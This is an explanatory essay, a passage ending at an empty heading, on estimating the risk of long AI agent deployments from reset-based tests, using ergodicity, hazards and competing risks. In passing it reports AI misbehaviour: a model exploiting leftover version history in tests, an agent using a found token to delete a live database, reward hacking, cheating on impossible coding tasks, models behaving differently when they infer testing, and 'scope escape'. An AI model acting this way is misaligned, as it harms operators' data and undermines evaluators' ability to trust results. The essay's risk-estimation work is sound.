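# Estimating the risk of long AI deployments from pre-deployment tests

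## What a test average measures and what a long deployment experiences

A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of tests that a developer runs on an AI system before releasing it, in part to estimate how often the system will do something harmful. Many of the systems now being tested are agents, programs in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. An agent's evaluation usually consists of many short, separate attempts and yields a rate, such as the number of harmful actions per thousand attempts. After release, however, a single copy of an agent may run for months, keep files and notes from its earlier work, and act on systems where certain mistakes are permanent. The test rate is still the natural starting point for estimating the risk of such a run, but the estimate takes several further steps. The methods for these steps come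 mostly from probability theory, reliability engineering and survival analysis (the statistics of how long things last before they fail).

### How an evaluation produces its average

Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes the standard way to test an agent. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success. The evaluator runs the agent on it several times, because a model's outputs vary from run to run, and a grader (a piece of code, another model or a person) scores each attempt. The grader often checks the final state of the environment instead of relying on the agent's own account. If a booking agent reports that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. The evaluator then averages the scores. A *test episode* is one such attempt, bounded in length and starting from a fresh or reset state.

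Anthropic advises evaluators to start every attempt from a clean environment, since leftover files or cached data can make many attempts fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. Leftovers can also inflate the agent's score. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. This is good advice for comparing models or measuring a rate, because each attempt can then count as separate evidence. But the resulting average contains no information about how the agent behaves when its own leftovers are present.

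Longer tasks do not by themselves change this. Some benchmarks keep an agent in one environment for 12 to 72 hours, but *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that each such test ends as soon as the agent meets its goal. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) concerns agents that "run indefinitely" and decide how and when to act across many sessions. For these agents, the natural thing to study is the *trajectory*, the whole sequence of one system's states and actions in one deployment.

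An agent's carried state is what it brings along from earlier work, and there is direct evidence that it matters. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini et al., 2026) adapted existing benchmarks so that agents worked through up to 20 assistant tasks or 40 programming tasks in a single session. In one sequence, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130 records. The script stayed in its home directory, and the agent reused it in later tasks with the limit still in place. Across the experiment, runs using scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs using scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. This comparison is observational, so differences between the tasks may account for some of the gap.

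In the same experiment, removing the resets changed GPT-5.4's average success rate on the programming tasks by only 0.2 percentage points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points. Someone who looked only at the average would have missed this drop.

Errors can also be present in a trajectory long before anyone could notice them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the original fault. In the median case, the fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. A language model did the annotation, and because the sample contains only failures, these figures don't measure how often agents fail. They do show how a test episode that stops early can count as a success when the fault has already occurred. The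 study also gives some idea of how useful a reset is. Restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that a restored agent would have followed again.

### The delivery robot

Even an agent with no memory can have a long-run risk that its test average does not reveal. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps, so a successful trip earns 90 points, but it leads through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot and ends all its future deliveries. A safe route avoids the crowd but takes 20 steps, so it earns 80 points. The direct route has the higher average per trip, at 0.99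 × 90, or about 89 points.

The ranking changes over many trips. A robot on the direct route has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of surviving 100 trips. On average it completes 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, so its expected lifetime total is about 8,900 points, even with no limit on the number of trips. A robot on the safe route passes that total after about 112 trips and keeps earning.

| Trips attempted | Chance that the direct-route robot still works | Expected total, direct route | Total, safe route |
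|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 |
| 23 | 79% | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 250 | 8% | 8,188 | 20,000 |

The safe route overtakes the direct route in expected points at the 23rd trip, even with no special aversion to risk. Taking an expectation is therefore fine if it covers the whole run, but multiplying the average for one trip by the number of trips is a mistake. For 250 direct trips, that multiplication gives about 22,000 points, which would be correct only if the owner received a free replacement robot immediately after every loss. A reset between test episodes in effect provides that replacement.

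An *ensemble average* is the average over many separate runs at the same point in time. If a thousand robots take the direct route, their ensemble average is 89 points on the first trip and about 33 on the hundredth, because by then most of them are wrecked and earn nothing. A test that resets after every trip measures only the first-trip average. A *time average* is the average along one run as it grows long. It is 80 points a trip for the safe route and zero for the direct route, because every robot on the direct route is eventually wrecked by the crowd and earns nothing from then on.

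A process is *ergodic* if its time average equals its ensemble average. Flipping a fair coin is ergodic because one coin flipped 10,000 times and 10,000 coins flipped once each both come up heads about half the time. The direct route is not ergodic, at least under the strict definition that Baumann and colleagues use, which requires the two averages to agree at every time step. On the first trip, they are 89 and 0.

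The equality fails here because of *absorbing failures*, which are failures after which the run cannot return to its earlier condition. The robot's destruction is an absorbing failure, but a late delivery is not. The *hazard* is the chance of failure at the next step, given no failure so far. For the direct route, it is 1% on every trip, whether the robot is new or has survived 200 crossings. The *ruin probability* is defined only for a stated horizon, and is the chance that an absorbing failure occurs within that horizon. For the direct route, it is 63% over 100 trips and 92% over 250.

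### The database agent

Software agents can also do damage of this kind. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). The hosting company, Railway, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and sent a deletion command, which Railway's system carried out immediately and with no way to undo it. The failure had looked absorbing, but Railway later recovered the data without any help from the agent.

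One incident doesn't give a failure rate, so the worked example from here on is invented, including its numbers. An agent maintains a company's databases, doing 50 tasks a day for 250 working days, or 12,500 tasks in all. Before release, the developer ran 10,000 test episodes, each starting from a reset, and 3 of them ended in an irreversible deletion, so the test average is 0.03%. The agent made no irreversible deletion in the other 99.97% of episodes, which makes it sound very safe.

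Suppose the hazard in deployment is the same 0.03% at every task. The chance that the year passes without a deletion is then 0.9997^12,500, or about 2%. The company therefore has about a 98% chance of permanently losing data at least once during the year.

Evaluators already use this multiplication on a small scale. One standard measure is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The database agent has a much higher success rate per attempt, but its *k* is 12,500.

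The same rate implies a much smaller risk to each customer when the tasks are spread across many customers. Suppose 12,500 separate customers each give the agent one task. The expected number of deletions is 3.75, just as it would be for the single company if work continued after each loss, but each customer faces a risk of only 0.03%. The test average is therefore a direct estimate of each customer's risk, but only one of the inputs needed to estimate the company's. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. The test record is evidence about single attempts, while a statement about deployment concerns a series of many attempts, which the paper calls a campaign.

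Little of the 98% comes from the deployment being larger than the test. *Exposure* is the number of attempts, tasks or hours during which a failure could occur, and the agent's exposure is only slightly larger in deployment (12,500 tasks) than in the test (10,000). The gap can be much wider. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) observes that a developer might test a system on thousands or millions of inputs before it receives billions in use. A dangerous prompt that occurs once in a hundred million inputs would probably be absent from a test set of a million but would appear about a hundred times in a deployment of ten billion. The database developer has an easier problem because the failure appeared in the test.

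### Errors in both directions

The 98% figure assumes that the test rate carries over unchanged, but actual results could be better or worse. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, note that evaluations across the industry generally rely on prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Models will usually fail more often on such prompts than in ordinary use. Carried state does not always do harm, either. Froger and colleagues report that in the sessions without resets, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reused what they had learned about a codebase, inspected fewer files and lost almost no accuracy. The deployment environment can also improve. After the PocketOS incident, Railway introduced a 48-hour delay before any deletion becomes final.

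The test rate can also be too low. Williams and colleagues tried to predict how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release by taking the openings of real past conversations and having the new model write the next reply. This worked reasonably well for most kinds of misbehaviour. But for what they call calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly), they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay environment and the real one. They also warn that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently, which could distort a rate in ways that are hard to detect from the test alone.

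For the database company, if the true rate were 21 times lower than the test rate, the chance of a deletion during the year would be about 16%. If it were 21 times higher, a deletion would be more likely than not before the end of the third day.

To improve on multiplying a single rate, the evaluator first decides whether the test average is the right quantity, then defines the failure, the unit of exposure and the ways a run can end. The next steps are to calculate the risk for a constant rate, test whether earlier events change later behaviour, and measure how the hazard changes during a run. These last two steps need test runs that resemble the deployment. The evaluator must also judge what a record without failures would prove, and estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in any test. Finally, the evaluator limits the agent's exposure based on these results and revises the estimate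 once the agent is deployed.

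## Deciding whether the test average is the right quantity

The database agent's test rate is an average over reset episodes, but the company wants to know about one agent's year of work. Baumann and colleagues, who supplied the delivery robot example, also give mathematical conditions under which an average over many episodes can replace an average over one long run. Few long deployments meet all of these conditions, and the one that fails determines what the evaluator has to estimate instead.

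### When the two averages agree

The theorems concern Markov chains, which are processes that move from state to state, where the chance of each move depends only on the current state. For a software agent, the state would have to include everything that affects what happens next, such as its files, memory, permissions and the condition of the database. Each move also has a reward. If the reward is −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average reward is the negative of the failure rate.

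Baumann and colleagues prove that the average along one run and the average over many runs converge to the same value under four conditions. First, there must be finitely many states. Second, the probabilities of moving between them must stay fixed, so that a given situation is as likely to lead to trouble in month ten as on day one. Third, the chain must have only one recurrent class, which is a group of states that the process never leaves after entering and in which it keeps returning to every state. All runs then end up in the same group, wherever they began. Fourth, the process must not move in a fixed cycle. If every agent alternated strictly between easy and hard tasks, starting with an easy one, the average over many agents at each step would keep alternating, while each agent's own average over time would settle. This condition is rarely a problem, because some chance of staying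 in the same state for a step is usually enough to break the cycle.

Baumann and colleagues call this result asymptotic ergodicity, since the two averages need to agree only in the long run. For the strict version, in which the averages agree at every step, they also assume that the process can get from any state to any other and that the run starts in the *stationary distribution*, the share of time the system spends in each state in the long run. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the reward never varies, the averages agree regardless of which states the system visits.

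The state in which each test episode starts can bias the test average. Suppose an invented support agent has a working folder that is either tidy or cluttered. On each task, a tidy folder has a 2% chance of becoming cluttered, and a cluttered one has a 10% chance of becoming tidy again. The agent gives a wrong answer on 0.1% of tasks with a tidy folder and 1% with a cluttered one. In the long run the folder is cluttered a sixth of the time, so the error rate is 0.25%. All four conditions hold, and every long run will have that rate. But a test that resets to a tidy folder before each task will give an error rate of 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of 2.5, no matter how many episodes it includes. In a deployment that starts with a tidy folder, the error rate would reach 0.24% after 20 tasks.

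### What breaks the conditions

The condition that probabilities stay fixed is the easiest to break. It can fail when a developer updates the model, the database grows, or users start giving the agent harder work. Baumann and colleagues add that an environment can seem to change from one agent's point of view because other agents in it are learning. Sometimes the state itself never settles into a steady pattern. A controller that keeps a water tank near a set level will reach one, but a robot rewarded for covering distance will not, because the distance keeps growing. An agent that appends to its own notes every day is more like the robot, since its notes also keep growing.

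Deployments may also fall into separate classes and never move between them. The delivery robot might work only in a small town or only in a big city, with different odds of destruction in each. Suppose half of all companies give the database agent access to live data, where it deletes something irreversibly on 0.06% of tasks, and half give it only a disposable copy, where it can do no permanent harm. The test average over both is 0.03%. Over 12,500 tasks, the risk is above 99.9% for a company in the live-data half and zero for a company in the other half. Applying the average rate to every company would wrongly give each one a risk of 98%.

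Baumann and colleagues list absorbing states among the things that break ergodicity, because no other state can be reached from them. This rules out their strict result, but the weaker theorem still applies if there is exactly one absorbing state and every run eventually reaches it. That state is then the only recurrent class, and there is no cycle. For the robot on the crowded route, the two long-run averages agree because both are zero.

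This is correct, but it doesn't help in planning a year's work. Two agents with constant hazards of 0.03% and 0.0003% have the same long-run average, but at 50 tasks a day the mean wait for the first deletion is 67 working days for the first agent and about 27 years for the second. The average over short test episodes doesn't give the timing either, unless the evaluator also knows how the hazard changes after the first task.

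*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for learning agents that work without resets, states that absorption is eventually certain if the hazard always stays above some fixed positive number. The chance of surviving is the product of the chances of surviving each step, so it shrinks to zero in that case. If the hazard instead keeps falling toward zero, indefinite survival may be possible. For example, if the database agent's hazard were 0.03% at the first task and then fell in proportion to the square of the task number, its chance of never making an irreversible deletion would be about 99.95% over an unlimited number of tasks. A test of first tasks would give 0.03% whether the hazard fell this way or stayed constant.

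*REVERSAL-BENCH* contrasts this with an agent that starts again after a set number of steps and so has limited time to fail. For the database agent, with a constant hazard and a reset after each day's 50 tasks, the risk per day is 1.5%. But a reset in a simulator restores the database as well as the agent. If the company only restarts the agent every night, a deleted table stays deleted, so the daily risk accumulates over 250 days and the yearly risk is again 98%.

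### The coin game

The averages can also differ without any absorbing state. Suppose a player starts with $100 and repeatedly tosses a fair coin, staking everything each time. Heads adds 50% to the player's wealth and tails removes 40%. The average outcome is a 5% gain, so expected wealth after *n* rounds is $100 × 1.05ⁿ. But a long sequence contains about as many tails as heads, and a head followed by a tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5.1% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

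After two rounds, the four equally likely sequences leave the player with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The mean is $110.25, which matches an average gain of 5% per round, but three of the four sequences lose money. Collins (2024), in *The psychological and genes’ eye view of ergodicity economics*, simulated 10,000 players over 100 rounds. Their mean final wealth was $22,303 and the median was $0.52, and 86% had lost money. The exact expectation is about $13,150, so even with 10,000 players the simulated mean was about 70% too high. A few very lucky players account for most of that mean.

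Whether the process is ergodic depends on which quantity we track. Farmer points out in *The Peters Paradox* that the coin is ergodic but the player's wealth is not. Similarly, an agent could make errors at a steady rate while the damage compounds, for instance if each faulty update corrupts a fixed share of the records that are still intact.

Changing the stakes from percentages to dollars removes the compounding. If heads always pays $50 and tails always costs $40, the average gain is $5 a round, whether averaged across players or over one player's long run. In Collins's simulation of this version, the mean after 100 rounds was $602 and the median $600. However, 5,433 of the 10,000 players had fallen to zero or below at some point. The simulation let them continue on credit, but if the game had ended at zero, more than half would have been out by the hundredth toss. A close match between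 the final mean and median therefore doesn't show that the risk of ruin is low.

In the original game, the player's choice of stake changes the picture a great deal.

| Share of wealth staked each round | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |
| A quarter | $346 | $186 | 69% |

Staking a quarter of one's wealth maximises long-run growth, at about 0.6% a round. Someone who maximises expected wealth would stake everything. Baumann and colleagues report that a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained on this game in the usual way, also learned a betting strategy that lost money over time.

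### Is the expectation at fault?

The mistake in the robot's case was averaging over one-trip episodes. An ordinary expectation over the whole sequence of trips already counts the robot's destruction, so the case is not a reason to reject expected values for long deployments.

The coin game is different because $13,150 is already an expectation over complete 100-round trajectories, including the losing ones. Whether to play depends on how much weight to give a 14% chance of finishing ahead, with a few enormous wins, against an 86% chance of losing money. Physicists and economists have argued about this for over a decade.

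Peters and Gell-Mann argue in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) that an expected value is meaningful for a lone decision-maker only if it matches what happens over time. They propose that a rational person should maximise the growth of wealth along a single run, which requires knowing how the gamble repeats. The quantity to average is the change in dollars if the stakes are fixed dollar amounts, and the change in the logarithm of wealth if they are percentages of wealth, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. They criticise a textbook for recommending that players repeat any game with a favourable expectation many times, on the grounds that their money is bound to grow. In the coin game, that advice would ruin almost everyone who followed it.

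Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, turned this into a broader criticism of economics. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, assigns each outcome a subjective value (its utility) and selects the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Peters claimed that the theory tacitly assumes ergodicity, as though people could share winnings with copies of themselves in parallel universes. He allowed that such an average may suit a large group that pools its gains and losses. For the same reason, a developer that insures thousands of customers against deletions can sensibly plan around the average loss, but a single uninsured customer can't.

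The economists Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) answer in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory does not assume that anyone receives the average. It ranks probability distributions, including those for choices that a person makes only once. The paper also gives an example against using average growth as the goal. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of either process A or process B. Process A always divides wealth by 1,000 in each round, leaving a tiny fraction of a cent at the end. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance that it multiplies wealth by 10^−200,000, which wipes out practically everything. B gives a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, but A has the higher average growth rate because B's rare loss is so extreme.

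Doctor and colleagues' example has three rounds, but they can build a similar one for any finite number of rounds. A defender of growth therefore gains little by objecting that three rounds are not the long run. Real deployments are finite too, and 12,500 tasks may or may not be enough for a long-run average to describe them.

Something similar happens with total loss. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which, as Collins notes, outweighs every other outcome however unlikely the loss is. If a deletion would reduce the company's value to zero, the growth criterion rules out an agent with a one-in-a-trillion risk of deletion as well as one with a 98% risk, so it can't be used to set a tolerable limit on that risk.

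*‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) shows when maximising growth and maximising expected utility give the same answer. For an investor choosing between shares and a safe asset, maximising growth means putting a fraction of wealth into shares equal to their expected extra return divided by the variance of returns. If the extra return is 5% a year and volatility is 20%, the investor should put 125% of their wealth into shares, borrowing the additional 25%. Expected utility with a standard utility function divides this fraction by the investor's risk aversion. The two methods agree when risk aversion is 1, which is logarithmic utility, but at 4 the investor should put only 31% into shares. Maximising growth therefore fixes how cautious the investor should be, whereas expected utility lets this depend on the preferences of the person who bears the loss.

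An experiment that Collins describes weakens the charge behind Toda's title, that the programme has produced few testable predictions. Skjold and colleagues (2024) had people choose between gambles under both dollar and percentage stakes. Their choices were close to risk-neutral with dollar stakes and close to logarithmic with percentage stakes, as Peters's theory predicts. Collins calls this a strong result despite doubts about the design, including the complicated payment scheme. But a company can't infer how much risk it should accept from evidence about how people choose.

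The sides still disagree. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe the programme as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen, Connaughton and colleagues (2023) answer in their *Reply* that Ford and Kay misunderstood the theory, and cite experiments in which it outperforms expected utility. Peters and Baumann both helped write the *Reply*, so the tutorial with the delivery robot comes from one side of this dispute, although its theorems don't depend on who is right. Ford and Kay (2024) maintain in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that their criticism remains unanswered.

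Evaluators can estimate risk without settling this debate. Ford observes in an online comment that any finite multiplicative game can be rewritten as a single bet on its final outcome, as long as the player doesn't care about the path. Two rounds of the coin game become one bet with a 25% chance of gaining 125%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of losing 64%. Both camps would calculate the same probabilities but disagree about whether to accept the bet. The evaluator should therefore estimate the probabilities for the complete run accurately and report the chance of ruin alongside the mean, so that the company can apply its own objective.

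### A checklist

Baumann and colleagues list empirically measuring how non-ergodic a system is as an open problem, so for now the evaluator has to judge from features of the deployment. If the answer to every question below is yes, the test average is the right quantity, and multiplying it by the number of sessions gives the expected number of failures. If any answer is no, the evaluator has reason to make a sequential estimate, which follows the run from task to task.

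| Question | Support chatbot | Coding agent | Database agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the decision concern separate sessions, not one long run? | Yes | If a person reviews each task | No |
| Does each session start afresh, as in the test? | Yes, if it has no memory | If the workspace is new each time | No |
| Can someone repair a failure so that work continues as before? | Usually | With version control and supervision | No |
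| Do conditions stay the same over time and across customers? | Roughly | Within similar projects | No, the data and its notes grow |
| Do losses simply add up, without compounding? | Yes | Usually, between tasks | No, a deletion can end the run |

Suppose a company's chatbot answers short questions about orders and opening hours. If it gives a wrong answer in 0.2% of representative test conversations and has 1,000 conversations a day, the company should expect about two wrong answers daily. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour from replayed conversations are rates of this kind. If the company added a memory that persists between conversations, it would also need to test whether old conversations affect new ones.

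For a coding agent, whether the test average is the right quantity depends largely on what counts as one session. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which analyses 2,518 agent runs on software and biology benchmarks, points out that one early error can compound across many later steps that depend on it. Averaging over single steps would therefore be unsafe. An average over complete tasks already includes this compounding, and it is a reasonable guide if each task starts from a clean copy of the code and a person checks the result before merging it.

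The test average is not enough when the same agent is left to work unattended overnight. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), Claude Code ended its own session in 2 of 27 trials because the search pattern in its command to stop certain processes matched the agent itself. Each time, the test loses one trial and moves on to the next. A supervised deployment would lose little more. But if the agent has ten such tasks in a queue and nobody is there to restart it, a constant rate of 2 in 27 gives a 54% chance that it will stop before finishing them. The rate is very rough with so few trials, but the queue still needs a sequential estimate.

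The database agent needs one by every criterion, but some of those criteria depend on the company's systems, which the company can change. If it kept frequent backups that the agent could not reach and that staff had practised restoring, a deletion might take an afternoon to repair. The company could then plan around the 3.75 deletions expected in a year at the test rate, provided that the rate holds as the agent's files accumulate. The remaining failure that could end the run would be losing the database and its backups together, which the 10,000 test episodes did not measure.

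## Defining the failure, the unit of exposure and the ways a run can end

The developer of the database agent counted 3 irreversible deletions in 10,000 episodes, but each episode ended with a reset, so nobody tried to get the data back. If staff could have restored the data in one of the three cases, the rate of absorbing failures would be 0.02%, and the chance of at least one during the year would fall from 98% to about 92%. If the agent had also sent customer records to an outsider in another episode, a count of deletions would not have included it. The evaluator needs to decide what counts as a failure before the test starts, since the estimate depends on it.

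### Which failures can be undone

*REVERSAL-BENCH* divides a system's states into recoverable and irreversible ones. It formally defines a state as irreversible if no sequence of actions available to the agent leads back to the conditions in which its tasks normally start. The idea is older than language models. According to *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for blocking risky tool calls, classical planning research calls an action reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state.

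The benchmark's tasks are simulated robot jobs that can go permanently wrong, for example when a robot pushes an object off a table, burns out a motor or tapes a box shut before packing it. A program called the reset oracle labels a state irreversible if every recovery it tries fails. It saves the simulator's complete state before these attempts and restores it afterward. The paper calls these labels a lower bound on irreversibility, but the search can also miss a recovery that exists and label a recoverable state irreversible.

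Each task also has a second version that is identical except that the robot can recover from the failure. In one task, a robot arm moves a cube near the edge of a table. With the narrowest margin, 95% of the runs by agents trained without resets ended with the cube out of reach. The second version adds a shelf just below the edge, within reach of the arm. The cube left the table just as often in this version, but no run ended in an irreversible state. An evaluator who knows only how often an agent makes a mistake therefore can't tell how often the mistake is absorbing.

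The robot cannot reach the cube on the floor, but a person could pick it up. A definition of failure therefore has to specify who may make the repair and with what means. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort software agents' actions into five classes on this basis. An action may have no effect, be exactly restorable, be compensable at a known and limited cost, be hard to recover from (because it takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort), or be irreversible. Three groups are enough to estimate a deployment's risk.

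| Group | Example | Repair | What to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable | A wrong answer that the user notices before acting on it | The agent or the user corrects it | Expected number of failures |
| Costly to repair | A broken build, where a change to the code stops the company's software from compiling | Staff fix it while other work waits | Expected number, repair cost and time lost |
| Absorbing | Data deleted with no usable copy, or leaked to an outsider | None | Chance of at least one during the run |

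Deleted data belongs in the last row only if the company can't restore it. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup can meet the first condition, but it can't undo a leak, because the outsider still has the data. If the company lets its own staff do the repair, it can drop the second condition and count their time as a cost.

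Restoring the old state can do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with text files, restoring a saved version removed the agent's edit but also erased what someone else had written since. In a database test, they undid the creation of a table by dropping it, which also deleted a row another user had since added. The database then looked just as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the starting state would have passed. These were a handful of constructed cases, so they can't show how often this happens in practice. Still, a recovery test should check that later work survives as well as the original data.

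People also disagree about the classes. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use, and one of them reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change. The evaluator should write down these assumptions, with examples, before anyone grades an episode.

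The evaluator also cannot assume that there will be a way to repair a failure. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on persistent agents, and mechanisms for undoing outside effects such as payments or deletions were even rarer. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a developer can always roll back an agent's context, but not always its outside effects.

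For the database agent, the evaluator can use the reset oracle's procedure. The exact state of a test database is easy to save and restore, which is impossible for a real robot and its surroundings. After each deletion, and before the reset, a colleague could try to recover the data using only the backups and permissions that the company will have in deployment. The evaluator would count the deletion as absorbing if the attempt failed, and as costly if it succeeded after an afternoon's work.

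### Choosing the unit of exposure

The agent's rate of 0.03% is per task, where a task is one request from the company's queue. Suppose the agent sends three commands per task on average, or 37,500 over the year. The same deletions then give a rate of 0.01% per command. Multiplying either rate by the matching number of units gives 3.75 expected deletions, but multiplying the rate per task by the number of commands would incorrectly give more than 11.

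The unit should also leave out work in which the failure can't happen. If only 4,000 of the 10,000 test episodes involved changing data, the rate is 0.075% for those tasks and zero for the rest. In a deployment where 80% of tasks change data, the expected number of deletions would be 7.5 instead of 3.75. If someone resubmits a task that the agent gave up on, the evaluator can count the retry as a new task or as part of the old one, but must count it the same way in the test and in the deployment.

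Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 102 evaluations of agent safety and found 17 different units of exposure, ranging from a single tool call to a minute of clock time. Evaluators can compare a hazard per tool call with a hazard per minute only if they know how many calls the agent makes per minute.

### How a run can end

Agents don't only succeed or fail. An agent may also give up, ask a person for help or run out of time, and each of these removes the chance that it will do damage later in the same run. Bouke represents this with competing hazards, a method from survival analysis for subjects who can leave a study in more than one way. The agent makes a series of attempts, up to a limit *K*. At each attempt, one of four things happens:

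- The agent completes the task within its permissions (approved completion).
- The agent declares the task impossible or hands it to a person, and takes no further action (safe stopping).
- An action has an effect outside what the operator has allowed (scope escape).
- The run continues. This includes attempts at a forbidden action that the environment blocks.

A monitor with the power to shut the agent down adds another ending. A monitor that only watches does not.

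A run still going after *K* attempts is censored, meaning the evaluator knows it had not ended by then but not how it would have ended. This treatment is valid only if the limit was fixed in advance. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a run that reaches a fixed step limit as censored, but not one that stops because the agent produced output the system could not read. The agent's own behaviour caused that stop, so the stop may be related to how the run would have turned out.

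Let *s*, *g* and *e* be the hazards of completion, safe stopping and escape at a given attempt, and let *h* be their sum. The chance of an escape within *K* attempts, called its cumulative incidence, is

F(K) = Σₜ eₜ × (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ₋₁), summed from t = 1 to K.

The terms in brackets give the chance that the run reaches attempt *t*, and *eₜ* is the chance of an escape when it does. The formula allows the hazards to change from one attempt to the next. If they stay constant, it simplifies to

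F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ].

Bouke illustrates this with a limit of 10 attempts and no safe stopping. If completion and escape each have a hazard of 0.01, the total hazard *h* is 0.02, and the chance of escape is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 0.091 (the paper prints 0.092). If both hazards are 0.10, the chance of escape is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 0.446. Adding a safe-stopping hazard of 0.10 to the second case gives the last row of this table.

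| Hazards per attempt | Escape within 10 attempts | Still running after 10 | Escape within 100 attempts | Escape with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion 0.01, escape 0.01 | 9.1% | 81.7% | 43.4% | 50% |
| Completion 0.10, escape 0.10 | 44.6% | 10.7% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Completion 0.10, escape 0.10, safe stopping 0.10 | 32.4% | 2.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A test with a limit of 10 would make the agent in the top row look about five times safer than the one below it, mostly because 82% of the top agent's runs had not finished. If the evaluator reported those runs as ordinary task failures, readers could not tell that a longer limit would bring many more escapes.

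A related mistake can occur in studies of hip replacements, where a patient who dies can no longer need a second operation. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* explains that treating such deaths as censoring overestimates the risk of reoperation, because the calculation assumes that the patients who left the study faced the same risk as those who stayed. In the middle row of the table, treating completed runs as censored would give an escape probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, instead of the correct cumulative incidence of 45%. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* points out that one minus the cumulative incidence is not the chance of avoiding every event. Here, the 55% of runs without an escape consist of 45% that were completed and 11% that were still going (the figures are rounded).

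The mistake can't arise when a run can end in only one way. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, measured how long agents waited before claiming a reward and censored those still waiting at step 20.

### From attempts to a year of tasks

When the database agent completes a task, it moves on to the next one and its year of work continues, so the evaluator needs to apply the model at two levels. Within a task, each command is an attempt, and the task ends in completion or deletion, whichever happens first. Over the year, each task is an attempt, and the hazard per attempt is the chance that a task ends in deletion.

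Suppose that at each command the agent has a 30% chance of completing the task, a 3% chance of stopping safely and a 0.01% chance of causing an irreversible deletion, with a limit of 20 commands. The formula gives a deletion risk of 0.03% per task, the same as the test rate. Now suppose that the task is impossible, perhaps because a file is missing, but the chances of stopping safely and of causing a deletion at each command stay the same. The agent sends more commands on average, so the deletion risk per task rises to 0.15%, about five times as high.

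With an impossible task and no limit, the chance of escape is *e*/(*e* + *g*), so an agent that never stops safely will eventually escape. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which the tests for a coding task contradict its instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a task for a person. But the benchmark didn't record these flags as a separate outcome, so its results can't show whether GPT-5 stopped when it would otherwise have cheated or became less inclined to cheat in general.

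Stopping early can also end runs that would have succeeded. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a policy of ending a run as soon as the model predicted that it could not finish. This saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens (units of text) used on failed runs, but losing those successes reduced the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If an evaluation scores every stop as a failure, a developer who tunes the agent to that score will have a reason to make it keep going.

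### Separating the agent from its environment

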